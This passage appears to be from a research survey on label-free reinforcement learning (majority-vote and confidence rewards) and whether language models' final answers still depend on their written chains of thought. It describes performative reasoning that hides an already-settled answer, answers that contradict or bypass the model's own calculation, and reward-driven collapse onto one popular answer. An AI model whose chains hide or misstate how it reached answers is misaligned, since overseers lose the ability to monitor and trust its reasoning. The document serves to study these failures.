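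High accuracy both with and without a chain of thought guarantees some agreement between a model's answers. If a model answers a share p of questions correctly without a chain and a share q correctly with one, it must be right both times on at least p + q − 1 of them. For Llama 2 70B on ARC Easy, this minimum is 0.924 + 0.918 − 1 = 0.842, so the model must have given the same answer on at least 84% of the questions, however it used its chains.

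One reply is that a valid measure of causal dependence should be related to accuracy, because a model that can answer without a chain of thought depends on it less. The relationship also does not hold for every measure, since *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent association between its measure of unfaithful answers and whether those answers were correct.

How much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning can also vary differently from how faithful that reasoning is. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought when they already held a strong belief about the question. Unfaithful reasoning was more common when their beliefs were weak.

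### Evidence from inside the model

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its chain of thought. The first used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict the answer from the model's internal activations. The second forced the model to answer early. The third had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial chain and judge whether it had settled on an answer.

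Two models were tested, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exams, and GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science set. On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the beginning, while the text monitor became as accurate only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and generally improved at similar rates.

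Boppana and colleagues summarise this with the difference between the slopes of the accuracy curves, averaged over the chain. A value near 0 means the monitor's accuracy rose about as fast as the other method's.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
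| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

They call a chain performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing it. The gap between the monitor and the other methods measures this failure to disclose. The evidence on whether answers depend on the chain comes from the forced answers, which were accurate early in the chain on MMLU-Redux but only much later on GPQA-Diamond.

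Signs of hesitation in the text partly reflected real uncertainty. On MMLU-Redux, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 chains. Those chains contained 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations or reversals per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. The researchers write that these occur "almost exclusively" when the model's beliefs shift, which seems too strong because they still appeared in the confident chains at almost half the rate.

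Boppana and colleagues also tested smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Forced answers lagged further behind the probes in these models, possibly because the prompt interrupts them in an unfamiliar way. The early-answering test may therefore miss early commitment in small models, which many label-free training experiments use.

Scalena and colleagues used only forced answers to locate the commitment boundary in gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Their science questions also came from GPQA-Diamond. On MATH-500, chains in which gpt-oss-20b favoured and then abandoned other answers averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for chains that went straight to the final answer, so some of the extra length was real deliberation.

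They then trained probes to recognise commitment from the model's activations and stopped the chain when a probe detected it. On MATH-500, stopping at the first detection cut 39% of the chain and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five detections in a row cut 26% and kept 98%. The lost accuracy at the first detection means the probe sometimes detected commitment too early or some of the later text still mattered.

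The two studies disagree about what determines early commitment. Boppana and colleagues emphasise question difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues find that the model family matters more. This may be because Scalena and colleagues left out questions that the model answered correctly without a chain of thought. Those are probably the easy questions, where early commitment is most common.

A probe may find information that the model does not use. Cox and colleagues trained probes on the last token before the chain of thought. The probes predicted the final answer almost perfectly on Anachronisms, with AUROCs of at least 0.988, but less well on logical deduction, with AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.88. To test whether the models used this information, they added the probe's direction to the model's activations while it wrote. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than adding random directions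 of the same size.

Steering shows that the direction influences the answer, but the influence may still pass through the written reasoning. In one case, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then gave an answer consistent with that claim. In other cases, the model wrote only true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. Those cases are better evidence that the answer bypassed the written reasoning.

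### What a before-and-after comparison has to control

Measured dependence on written reasoning can fall after training just because the model can answer more of the questions directly. Suppose a researcher removes the written reasoning on 100 questions, which changes 10% of the answers to questions the model can answer directly and 70% of the answers to the rest. If training raises the number of questions the model can answer directly from 40 to 70 and leaves both rates the same, the number of changed answers falls from 46 to 28.

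| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answers, questions it can answer directly | 4 of 40 | 7 of 70 |
| Changed answers, other questions | 42 of 60 | 21 of 30 |
| Total changed answers | 46 of 100 | 28 of 100 |

Dependence falls from 46% to 28%, although the model uses its chains exactly as before on each type of question. The fall is real, and an overseer can now learn less from the chains about how the model reached its answers. But gold rewards could have produced the same fall, so a gold-trained comparison model should have similar accuracy to this model both with and without a chain.

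The result also depends on how researchers decide which questions are hard. If they exclude every question that the trained model can answer directly, they may discard the questions it learned to answer without its chain. In the example, they would find 70% dependence before and after training and conclude that training had no effect. If they keep the 60 questions that were hard for the original model, dependence falls from 70% to 40%, and they can use a gold-trained model to estimate how much of that fall to expect from improvement alone.

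*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses a different filter, keeping only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a chain. This suits its purpose of comparing the concepts active inside the model in the two conditions. It would be a poor choice for measuring dependence on the chain, because it removes every case in which the chain changed the answer.

One attempt is not enough to classify a question as hard. Angdembay and colleagues collected problems that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong at first but answered correctly with a hint. On a fresh attempt without the hint, it solved 59% of them.

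Training can also store answers to particular questions in the model's parameters. Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models may store the information from a reasoning chain in the same way and use it without writing it down. Test-time training makes stored answers especially likely, because the model trains on the same questions that researchers later use to score it. Tests of dependence should therefore include new questions, or old ones with different numbers. Accuracy alone will not reveal stored answers, because some of them may be majority answers that are wrong.

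Chain length affects any measure that uses fractions of the chain. A model that settles on its answer after 200 tokens is halfway through a 400-token chain. If training removes most of the later checking and shortens the chain to 250 tokens, the same point is 80% of the way through. If training lengthens the chain to 800 tokens, it is 25% of the way through. The model would seem to depend more on its chain in the first case and less in the second, even if it did the same calculation each time. Reporting the point in tokens as well as a fraction would show that it had not moved.

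The diversity of answers needs a separate control because consensus rewards directly reduce it. With the five, two and one split of the opening example, the probability that two independent samples agree is:

$$\left(\tfrac{5}{8}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{2}{8}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^2 \approx 0.47$$

Suppose a researcher inserts a harmless mistake at the start of the chain and has the model rewrite the rest. Before training, about 53% of the answers would change by chance. If training makes every rollout end in 12, none would change, and the model would seem to have stopped depending on its chain. To correct for this, the researcher can let the model continue from the same point without the mistake and measure how often the answer changes anyway.

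Other measures may err in the opposite direction. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* found higher unfaithfulness scores when the model was less certain of its answer, with correlations between 0.330 and 0.796, so a loss of diversity could make a model look more faithful. A fully collapsed model gives the same answer to every question, much like Pythia 70M, which favoured one letter. Its answers depend on neither the chain nor the question. Researchers can detect this by reordering the options or comparing answers across questions.

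Finally, training may change how a model responds to the prompt that forces an early answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) notes that asking for only the answer may make a model process the question differently. Suppose 20% of forced answers are unreadable before training and none are afterwards. If researchers count unreadable answers as changed, measured dependence could fall by up to 20 percentage points because the model has learned the answer format. Counting unreadable answers separately and trying several wordings of the prompt is safer. Researchers should also check that the answer forced after the full chain matches the one the model gave on its own.

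## What rewarding agreement does to the link between chain and answer

The best-known consensus reward comes from test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the method of Zuo and colleagues, which trains a model on a benchmark's own questions without their gold answers. The model samples 64 rollouts for each question, and the training program takes the most common final answer, â, as the target. The program then trains on 32 of those rollouts and rewards each one according to its answer:

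$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = \hat{a} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This formula does not include the chain. Mehrish and Vascon (2026) point out in *CoRE* that a well-supported derivation and a lucky guess therefore earn the same reward.

### Hard and soft votes

Ye and colleagues use a soft version of the reward, which gives each rollout the share of its group that reached the same answer:

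$$r_i = \frac{n(a_i)}{G}$$

Here n(aᵢ) is the number of rollouts with that answer and G is the group size. In the opening example, with five rollouts ending in 12, two in 15 and one in 20, the two versions compare as follows:

| Final answer | Rollouts | Hard reward | Advantage | Soft reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | 0.625 | +0.76 |
| 15 | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | 0.25 | −1.07 |
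| 20 | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | 0.125 | −1.68 |

The soft reward ranks 15 above 20, which helps if 15 is correct, but it still pushes the model towards 12. If p(a) is the probability that the model gives answer a, the average soft reward in a large group is the sum of p(a)² over all answers, which is the probability that two samples agree. That sum is highest when the model always gives the same answer to a question, so both versions of the reward favour such a model.

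The evidence on whether hard or soft rewards work better is mixed. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a hard vote discards information about minority answers, which are sometimes correct. When Ye and colleagues replaced their soft reward with a hard one, average scores fell by roughly half a point or less on three models. But Wilson and colleagues found that hard votes gave updates slightly closer to those from gold rewards. The cosine between the expected update and the expected gold-reward update, which is 1 when they point the same way, was 0.997 for a hard vote and 0.961 for a reward that is on average proportional to an answer's frequency.

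Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, choose the target by weighting each vote according to the model's confidence while writing, so two confident votes for one answer can outweigh three less confident votes for another. The reward still depends only on whether a rollout's answer matches the target. Mehrish and Vascon grade rollouts that share an answer by how similar the wording of their chains is. The chain then affects the reward, but a model could earn that reward with stock phrases that don't affect its answer.

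### Two ways to make the popular answer more likely

The probability of a rollout is, again, the probability of its chain, π(c | q), times the probability of its answer after that chain, π(a | q, c). With â as the target, the expected hard reward is the total probability of reaching â through any chain:

$$J = \sum_c \pi(c \mid q)\,\pi(\hat{a} \mid q, c)$$

Differentiating this product gives the direction in which training moves the model's parameters:

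$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\pi(\hat{a} \mid q, c)\,\big(\underbrace{\nabla \log \pi(c \mid q)}_{\text{chain term}} + \underbrace{\nabla \log \pi(\hat{a} \mid q, c)}_{\text{answer term}}\big)\Big]$$

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) derives this formula for gold answers. The formula also holds for a majority answer if the target stays fixed while the update is computed. The chain term favours chains that tend to lead to â. The answer term makes â more likely after the chains the model already writes. GRPO estimates both terms from sampled answers and multiplies them by the same advantage.

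Suppose that 62.5% of a model's chains work out to 12 and the rest to 15. The model gives the answer its chain worked out 90% of the time and the other answer 10% of the time, so it answers 12 in 60% of rollouts. Either term could raise this to 90% on its own:

| | Chains that work out to 12 | P(12) after such a chain | P(12) after a chain that works out to 15 | P(12) overall | Effect of swapping the chain |
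|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.5% | 90% | 10% | 60% | 80 points |
| Chain term only | 100% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 80 points |
| Answer term only | 62.5% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |

Both trained models earn the same reward, but the model produced by the answer term outputs 12 as often after a chain that works out to 15 as after one that works out to 12. Its answer therefore no longer depends on which chain it wrote.

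Real training combines the two terms, and the answer term is weak wherever the chain already settles the answer. If the model gives â with probability p after a chain, a small increase in the score (logit) of â raises that probability at a rate of p(1 − p). This rate falls from 0.25 when p is 0.5 to about 0.01 when p is 0.01. After a chain that ends "so the total is 15", the model almost never answers 12, so the answer term has little effect. The term acts mainly on chains that leave the answer open, where it teaches the model to give the popular answer.

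A model can learn to give a final answer that contradicts its own finished calculation. In one rollout from Ye and colleagues' majority-vote training, the task is to add the positions of a graph's two vertical asymptotes. In its chain, the model finds them at −2/3 and −1 and correctly adds them to get −5/3, but it then gives 1 as its final answer.

Ye and colleagues explain this with parameters that all questions share. In their simplified model, part of each answer's score is a bias that does not depend on the question. If 1 is the majority answer on many questions, training raises its bias. This makes 1 more likely on every question, and so more likely to be the majority answer again. Once the model always answers 1, all rollouts agree and the updates stop. They prove that this collapsed state is stable, but not that every run reaches it. The proof also treats the answer as a function of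 the question alone, so it explains how one answer spreads across questions better than how a model stops using its chains.

### How much information the chain can carry

Agreement also limits how much answers can vary with the chain. The mutual information I(chain; answer | question) measures how much knowing the chain reduces uncertainty about the answer to a given question. It is the entropy of the answer before the chain is known minus the entropy that remains afterwards:

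$$I(\text{chain}; \text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = H(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - H(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{chain})$$

The remaining entropy cannot be negative, so:

$$I(\text{chain}; \text{answer} \mid \text{question}) \le H(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$$

If five of eight rollouts end in 12 and the other three in 15, the limit is:

$$-\tfrac{5}{8}\log_2\tfrac{5}{8} - \tfrac{3}{8}\log_2\tfrac{3}{8} \approx 0.95 \text{ bits}$$

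If training changes the split to 99 to 1, the limit falls to 0.08 bits. Someone who knows the question can then predict the answer almost perfectly, so reading the chain can add very little.

The model may still be using its chain. The bound covers only chains that the model writes, whereas a perturbation test gives it chains that it would not have written. Consider a model that always copies the last number in its chain. If training makes all its chains end in 12, its answer is always 12, so the answer's entropy and its mutual information with the chain are both zero. But if a researcher changes the last number to 15, the model answers 15 and passes the perturbation test.

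Mutual information is zero for both trained models in the table above, because the first always writes chains that work out to 12 and the second answers 12 equally often after either kind of chain. Yet swapping the chain changes the probability of 12 by 80 percentage points in the first model and not at all in the second. Answer entropy can therefore fall whether the chain has a strong causal effect on the answer or none, and only an intervention can distinguish the two cases.

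### What a gold answer changes

Gold rewards also reduce answer entropy, since a model that always gives the correct answer has none. Their gradient also has an answer term. If a chain mistakenly works out to 12 when the correct answer is 15, that term makes 15 more likely after the faulty chain. Gold rewards can therefore also teach a model to ignore what it has written.

Gold and consensus rewards differ most on questions that the model cannot solve. If none of its rollouts is correct, every gold reward is zero, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. A majority vote still rewards the most common wrong answer and pushes the model towards it. Consensus training therefore reduces answer entropy even on questions too hard for the model. Lanham and colleagues found that answers generally depended most on the chain on tasks where models did worst without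 one, so answers to these questions may have the most dependence to lose.

Consensus rewards also give the maximum reward to a model that answers 1 to every question. Ye and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting. By the last 50 training steps, nearly all its answers were 1, although only about 2.4% of the gold answers were. Its accuracy had dropped from 44.0% to 2.4%, while its average reward had risen from 1.354 to 1.996 out of 2. One of those two points was for giving a readable answer.

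Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that the difference is small early in training. On five models, the expected updates from majority votes and gold answers had a cosine similarity of 1, within error. If the updates point the same way, a single step with either reward should have much the same effect on the link between chain and answer. But the comparison covers whole rollouts, and answers are usually a few tokens at the end of a long chain, so a difference confined to the answer term could be hard to detect.

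In a majority-vote run with Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues found that small errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than they would have if their directions were random. Over 20 steps, the gap between the model's consensus reward and its accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15, while in the matching gold run it stayed between 0.09 and 0.10. The majority-vote run was therefore giving increasing weight to wrong majority answers.

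### Blocking the answer term

Ye and colleagues tested whether the answer term causes collapse by removing it. Their method, outcome-masked GRPO (OM-GRPO), computes rewards from final answers as usual but zeroes the gradient on tokens inside the final answer box, so only the chain and the formatting around the answer contribute to updates. The mask also removes the penalty for drifting from the original model on the answer tokens.

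OM-GRPO combines this mask with the soft reward and extra votes. To get these votes, the program prompts the model with pairs of its own solutions and has it write a short final answer to the question. The model does not train on these answers. Ye and colleagues trained three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, using eight rollouts per problem.

They measured how far each model moved from its original version, separately for answer tokens and reasoning tokens. Under ordinary majority voting, divergence rose sharply on answer tokens and much more slowly on reasoning tokens. This is good evidence that the answer term had an effect, because divergence on an answer token compares the probabilities the two versions give it after the same question and chain. It does not by itself show that answers depended less on the chain, since a model that copies its chain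 more reliably would also diverge on answer tokens. But the model trained with majority voting ended up answering 1 to nearly every question, which copying cannot explain unless its chains also came to end in 1.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty encourages this pattern. The penalty adds up over tokens, so changing a two-token answer adds far less to it than changing hundreds of tokens of reasoning. Both changes earn the same reward if they produce the same agreement.

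With the mask, answer-token divergence stayed low and training remained stable for ten passes over the data. When Ye and colleagues kept the soft reward and the extra votes but removed the mask, the collapse returned. They also tried reducing the answer gradient instead of removing it:

| Share of the reward gradient applied to answer tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 (full mask) | Stable |
| 0.25 | Stable, with accuracy close to the full mask |
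| 0.50 | Gradual decline |
| 0.75 | Rapid collapse |

A version that rewarded answer tokens only for correct formatting was about as stable as the full mask. So the instability seems to come from rewarding answer tokens for agreement, though a small amount of this reward is harmless.

Average benchmark scores show much smaller differences:

| Model | Gold reward | OM-GRPO | OM-GRPO without the mask | Majority voting |
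|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 35.55 | 35.19 | 34.20 | 32.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.53 | 31.21 | 30.68 | 30.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.90 | 43.25 | 42.15 | 41.42 |

The differences are small partly because Ye and colleagues used the best checkpoint to score baselines that later collapsed. Larger models also collapse less severely. With majority voting, the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 76.31% to 79.77% and then fell to 75.09%, while with OM-GRPO it ended at 80.25%.

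The mask also seems to keep answers more consistent with the reasoning. An evaluator judged whether the reasoning in solutions to AIME 2025 problems supported the final answer. The score was 50% after training with majority voting and 80% after OM-GRPO. When a chain does not support its answer, as with −5/3 and 1, the answer probably came from somewhere else. But a chain that supports its answer may still be post hoc, so the score measures soundness more directly than dependence.

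Ye and colleagues report no early-answering test, or any other test that alters chains, in the main text or the appendices. Their claim that the mask makes the answer a consequence of the reasoning therefore rests on the gradient argument, the divergence measurements and the ratings. The gradient argument could be tested by corrupting chains. If the mask mostly preserves how the model turns chains into answers, corruption should change more answers after OM-GRPO than after ordinary majority voting.

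Even with a mask on the final answer, the model can state its answer early in the chain. If a chain opens with "the answer is probably 12", those words are outside the box and receive the full advantage. Training could make such openings more common. The model could then write several paragraphs that contribute nothing and copy the guess into the box, in which case the answer would still depend on the chain, but only on its first sentence.

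Ye and colleagues argue that the drift penalty prevents the reasoning from collapsing, because the penalty for collapse grows with the length of the chain. This assumes that collapse changes a fixed fraction of the tokens. An early guess changes only a few, so its penalty would be small. Ye and colleagues also report that the chains within a group never became uniform during training, but chains can open with the same guess and differ afterwards.

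Even with the mask, updates to the reasoning can still change how the model turns chains into answers, because the same parameters produce both reasoning and answer tokens. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes SPINE, another way to limit updates, which trains only on tokens where the model is uncertain and the reasoning could branch. This would usually exclude an answer that the chain has already stated, but could include the first words of an early guess.

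### How early in training the winner is settled

As training continues, the model usually settles on one answer to each question. This can happen early, and the answer may be wrong. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through TTRL with three models. They found that 44.5% of the problems were solvable from the start and stayed that way, 0.7% were newly learned, and 21.6% were solvable at first but later answered less accurately.

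Their early-warning signal is the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. It usually rises early in training, then falls as the majority answers stabilize. On MATH-500, correct answers made up 41.1% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's samples while the flip rate was high, but only 3.3% after it collapsed. Once the share of correct answers to a problem had fallen, it rarely recovered.

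Average accuracy can rise even when a model gets worse at many problems. By the end of training, the Llama model had declined on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems and newly learned only 0.2%, yet its overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. It became more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time, and those gains outweighed the losses. The stronger Qwen3-4B declined on only 0.8% of problems and newly learned 0.4%.

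Wilson and colleagues report more favourable results on 134 difficult problems that were not used in training. The majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was correct on 13 of those 66, while only 4.4% of the initially correct majorities had become wrong. Their model was closer to Lin and colleagues' strongest one. They also trained briefly on a large, varied set of problems, whereas TTRL trains on the same questions many times and so has more chances to reinforce the same mistake.

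Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate which answer is likely to win. They trained three models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as locked in when one option reached 95% probability. In the sets they kept training for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked in, and no other option later became more probable than the locked-in one.

When two answers start close together, chance in the first few votes can decide between them. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own independent score, the probability that the initial runner-up wins is approximately:

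$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx P\left(Z > \frac{\zeta_0}{\bar{\sigma}\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

Z is a standard normal variable, ζ₀ is the initial gap between the two scores, η is the effective size of a training step, and σ̄ measures the accumulated noise from the votes. If the fraction is 0.52, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. Making the steps four times larger halves the fraction and raises the runner-up's chance to about 40%, because random variation in the first few samples then has more influence.

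In a real network, updating one answer also changes the scores of the others, so Hwang and colleagues had to measure these side effects before training. Before any run, and without fitting to the results, they predicted the winners better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes did. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly treats the reliability of a majority answer as dependent on the question and the limited number of rollouts sampled.

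The models in Hwang and colleagues' experiments answered with a single token and wrote no chain, so the gradient had no chain term and training acted only on the answer. These results show that majority voting can produce lock-in without any reasoning, but not how often it does so when the model can also change its chains.

Lock-in during training is different from settling early within a chain. The commitment point that Parekh and Goyal and others study is a position in one chain, whereas lock-in is a stage of training after which nearly all rollouts for a question agree. Either can occur without the other:

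| | Rollouts for the question disagree | Rollouts for the question agree |
|---|---|---|
| Each chain settles early | Five chains open by guessing 12 and three by guessing 15, and each keeps its guess | All eight chains open by guessing 12 |
| Each chain settles late | Eight full calculations give different results | Eight full calculations all give 84 near the end |

The bottom-right case is the most reassuring for an overseer. The model always reaches the same answer but still has to work it out each time. Lin and colleagues' flip rate and Hwang and colleagues' 95% threshold cannot distinguish this case from the one above, because both measure only final answers. Early answering can tell them apart because it shows what the model would answer before doing the calculation.

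### Training on the test questions

TTRL gives a model an unusually good opportunity to memorise answers. Zuo and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 for 80 passes, with 32 training rollouts per problem in each pass, for a total of 2,560 rollouts per problem. The chains vary between rollouts, but the question stays the same, and so does the target once the majority vote stops changing. The answer term can therefore teach the model to produce the answer from the question without using the chain.

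The opportunity ends once all of a question's rollouts agree. With only 30 problems, each problem's rollouts also make up a larger share of every update than in the large, varied batches Wilson and colleagues studied. They warn that errors may accumulate when training repeats the same questions.

Zuo and colleagues trained a model on the MATH-500 test questions with TTRL and compared it with one trained on the same questions with gold answers. The two accuracy curves were close. They take this as evidence that TTRL works well, since training on the gold answers is roughly the best any method could do on those questions. But memorisation could contribute to both curves, so their similarity does not show that either model was reasoning.

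Some of their other results are hard to explain by memorisation alone. Training on one benchmark also improved scores on others, whose answers the model had no chance to memorise. On the AMC competition problems, the trained model's accuracy on single attempts was more than 20 points above the original model's majority-vote accuracy. Memorising the original majority answers could not have produced this gain, although the model could have learned better answers during training and then memorised those.

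Ye and colleagues' test-time experiments show how little a model's answers can vary after training. Majority voting lowered the average score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 36.92 to 35.09, which they interpret as convergence on wrong answers. That average combines two measures. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 27.6% to 33.2%, while the share of problems solved at least once in several attempts fell from 46.3% to 37.0%. On AIME 2024, the original model solved 7 of the 30 problems at least once in 16 attempts. The trained model solved only 2, both in all 16 attempts.

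This is clear evidence of lock-in, but the model could be either recalling those two answers or calculating them reliably. To find out which, researchers could make it answer without a chain, both on the training problems and on new ones of similar difficulty, and count how often its answer matches the one it gives after a full chain. If training raises the match rate much more on the training problems, the model has probably memorised some of the answers. If the rate rises equally on both sets, the model has more likely become better at solving such problems without writing anything down.

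## What rewarding confidence in every token does to the chain

Most of the tokens in an output belong to the chain, so a confidence reward mainly favors predictable reasoning. Careful calculation and empty padding can both be predictable, which makes it harder to work out how this reward affects the answer's dependence on the chain than it is for a consensus reward.

### What the reward averages

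At each position t, the model gives a probability p_t(v) to every token v in its vocabulary V. Intuitor's reward, self-certainty, measures how far these probabilities are from a uniform distribution U, which gives every token the same probability. For an output of T tokens, Zhao and colleagues define it as:

$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big)$$

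D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, instead reward low entropy, a method known as entropy minimisation:

$$r = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

The two rewards can rank the same pair of distributions differently. In a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.59 and a self-certainty of 0.90. Probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.79 and a self-certainty of 1.27. Entropy minimisation rewards the first distribution more because it has a clear favourite, while self-certainty rewards the second more because it nearly rules out two tokens. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally,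 so it depends heavily on how little probability the model gives the tokens it will not choose.

Both formulas average over the entire output. If a chain has 200 tokens and the answer has 2, the answer gets 2/202 of the weight, about 1%. Raising the score of both answer tokens by 10 adds 0.099 to the average, the same as raising the score of every chain token by 0.1. The reward therefore directly favors predictable text, and confidence in the answer adds little to it.

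The pressure on the answer is weak for another reason. Once the model has written a chain c, the chain's contribution to the reward, u_c, is the same whatever answer follows. Averaged over the answers the model might give, its effect on the answer tokens cancels, because the probabilities of all answers always add up to 1:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid q, c)\,u_c\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid q, c) = u_c\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid q, c) = 0$$

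The answer's own 1% also does little to favor one answer over another. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* that self-certainty and token entropy depend on the probabilities at each position, not on which token the model samples. An output that ends with a one-token answer therefore earns the same reward whether that answer is 12 or 15. Under a consensus reward, by contrast, the answer term directly makes the popular answer more likely. A confidence reward should therefore be less likely to teach a model to work out −5/3 and then answer 1, which Ye and colleagues saw happen under majority voting.

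This argument is approximate, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group and each sampled chain gets only one answer. It also assumes training treats the score as a fixed reward. When Zhao and colleagues instead adjusted the model's probabilities directly to maximise self-certainty, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed.

### When settling early pays

A model can still settle on an answer inside the chain, for example by opening with a guess. Under a whole-output reward, this pays only if it makes the later tokens easier to predict. The following figures are invented, but they show how the entropy reward treats four outputs with 200 chain tokens and 2 answer tokens:

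| Output | Entropy per chain token | Entropy per answer token | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.298 |
| Opening guess, later text no easier to predict | 2.0 for the guess, then 0.30 | 0 | −0.305 |
| Opening guess, later text slightly easier to predict | 2.0 for the guess, then 0.28 | 0 | −0.286 |
| Stock phrases that leave the answer open | 0.05 | 1.0 | −0.059 |

Guessing lowers the reward somewhat because the model is unsure what to guess. The model makes up for this if the rest of the chain becomes easier to predict by only about 0.008 per token. But the stock phrases earn by far the highest reward, although they leave the answer most uncertain.

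Text may well be easier to predict once a model has settled on an answer. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, used token entropy to decide when reasoning models could stop writing. This cut computation by 25% to 50% without losing accuracy, so low entropy often accompanied an answer that was already correct. But these models had not been trained to be confident, and the correlation could come from a completed calculation as easily as from an early guess.

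Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, prove that the predictability of later text can decide which answer wins. In their simplified model, an output has two tokens. The first is B, C or W, and only C is correct. The second token is least predictable after B, more predictable after C and most predictable after W. Training on self-certainty changes the probability of each first token b as follows:

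$$p_\theta(b) \propto p_0(b)\,e^{d_b\theta}, \qquad d_B = 0,\; d_C = 1,\; d_W = 2$$

Here p₀ is the initial probability, and θ starts at 0 and grows throughout training.

| θ | B (wrong) | C (correct) | W (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 2.19 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 73% |

Accuracy first rises because C leads to more predictable text than B, then falls towards zero as the model increasingly chooses W. If the first token stands for an opening guess and the second for the rest of the chain, the model ends up choosing the guess followed by the most predictable text. Real models differ from this setup in many ways, and the proof leaves out the penalty for drifting from the original model.

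The incentives change if the reward covers only the answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists one such reward, used in a method called RLSF and based on the gap between the two highest probabilities at each answer token. Suppose that after one chain, the model gives its top two choices probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, a gap of 0.3. If the chain instead states an answer, the model copies it with a probability of perhaps 0.99, and the gap is close to 1. This raises the reward by about 0.7 when it is averaged over the answer alone, but by about 0.007 when it is averaged over all 202 tokens.

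Under an answer-only reward, a model can raise its reward directly by settling on an answer. If it is certain of that answer before it writes anything, it gets nearly the full reward whatever its chain contains, so a one-line guess can score as high as a full calculation.

### Which tokens say anything about correctness

Confidence training can only improve reasoning if the model is more confident in its better solutions. Prabhudesai and colleagues measured how well the entropy of different parts of a response predicted its accuracy. The last part of the response was a much better predictor than the first part, and the final answer tokens alone were a poor one. This does not match what they state in their introduction, that the final answer tokens are especially informative. These tokens may predict accuracy poorly because a chain usually states its answer before the answer box, so the model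 copies it confidently whether or not it is right.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, reached a different conclusion about answer tokens. They tested five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. In four of the models, certainty in the answer tokens best predicted which of several responses to the same question was correct. The two findings do not strictly conflict, because Zhou, Zhu and colleagues used different models and a different certainty score, and compared only responses to the same question.

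Those within-question comparisons are the ones that matter for GRPO. Zhou and colleagues found that certainty averaged over the whole response better predicted which questions a model would get right than which of its responses to a given question were correct. On the second task, every score they tried was close to chance for gpt-oss-20b. For both Qwen models and the larger Gemma model, negative entropy was near or below chance, while self-certainty did better.

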